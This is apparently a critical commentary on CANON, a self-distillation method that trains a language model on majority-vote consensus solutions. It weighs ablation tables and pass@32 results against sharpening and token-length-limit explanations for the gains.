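Gkountouras and colleagues use the vote to choose which solution to give a frozen copy of the model that does the labelling. Their method, CANON, samples 32 solutions to each problem, finds the majority answer, and picks the solution with the highest average log-probability per token among those that reach it. Training then follows on-policy self-distillation, except that the labelling copy is given this consensus solution instead of one known to be correct. Every output enters training, including those that disagree with the vote.

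They also varied the text that the labelling copy reads and kept everything else the same. The scores are Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy over 32 samples per question, after training on each test's questions without the answers.

| Text shown to the labelling copy | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Placeholder with no content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| Majority answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 |
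| Consensus solution to another problem | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| Consensus solution to this problem (CANON) | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Correct solution | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The placeholder run is the closest to an unselected baseline, and it gained less than a point. Most of CANON's gain therefore depends on a solution to the problem at hand. In the earlier self-distillation experiments, another problem's solution worked just as well. Ordinary SFT on the same consensus solutions reached only 67.4% on AMC. Filtering the training outputs lowered CANON's AMC score to 73.0% when it trained only on solutions that agreed with the majority, and to 72.1% when it used only problems where the majority had at least half of the votes.

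The change in accuracy depended on the original vote, as expected from the opening example. Across 1,493 results for individual problems from three models, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half of the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where the most common answer was wrong and had at least half. Only 41 results were of the second kind, so accuracy still rose on average.

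Sharpening explains some of the changes. The average share of votes for the most common AMC answer rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and more votes for answers that were already winning would also raise single-attempt accuracy. But Gkountouras and colleagues argue that sharpening alone can't explain two other changes. It can't correct a wrong majority answer, because it only makes the most common answer more common. It also shouldn't regularly produce correct answers to problems where the original model never produced one.

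| Test | Problems | Majority accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 83 | 83.1 → 85.5 | 85.5 → 90.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 56.7 → 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3 → 46.7 | 46.7 → 63.3 |
| GPQA | 198 | 62.1 → 64.7 | 74.2 → 73.7 |

The rise in majority accuracy is the better argument in principle, but it rests on very few problems. On AMC, three majorities changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Across AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA, 19 changed to right and 11 to wrong. If both directions were equally likely, a result at least that favourable would occur about 10% of the time. Two more training runs on AMC gave majority accuracies of 84.3% and 86.8%, also above the original 83.1%, but they used the same problems.

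The rise in pass@32 is clearer. The trained model solved every AMC problem that the original solved, plus four that the original missed. In a new test with 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 78 of the 83 problems and the original solved 72. These results show no sign of the crossover in which a trained model falls behind the original when both get many attempts.

But sharpening can sometimes raise pass@32. A correct answer with a probability of 2% fails to appear in 32 attempts about 52% of the time. If the wrong answers are so scattered that the correct one is still the most common, sharpening makes it more likely to appear. So a problem that the original model "never solved" may be one it solves rarely.

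The length limit is another possible explanation. Gkountouras and colleagues stopped every response at 4,608 tokens and counted responses with no final answer as wrong. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 32.5% on AIME 2024 before training and 44.6% after it. In the Apple experiments, what appears to be the same model scored 61.3% without any training, so the limit probably cut off many of its solutions. On the three mathematics tests, the original model found the right answer at least once on 102 of 143 problems, and on 99 of those the right answer was also its most common one. This fits the explanation that many of the failures were unfinished solutions rather than wrong answers.

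If CANON teaches the model to finish sooner, single-attempt accuracy, vote share, majority accuracy and pass@32 could all rise without any new mathematical ability. Lowering the limit to 3,072 tokens reduced the original model's AMC score by 8.7 points and the trained model's by 7.3, so both models' scores still depended on the token limit. Training and testing with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and counting unfinished responses separately, would show how much of the improvement remains.
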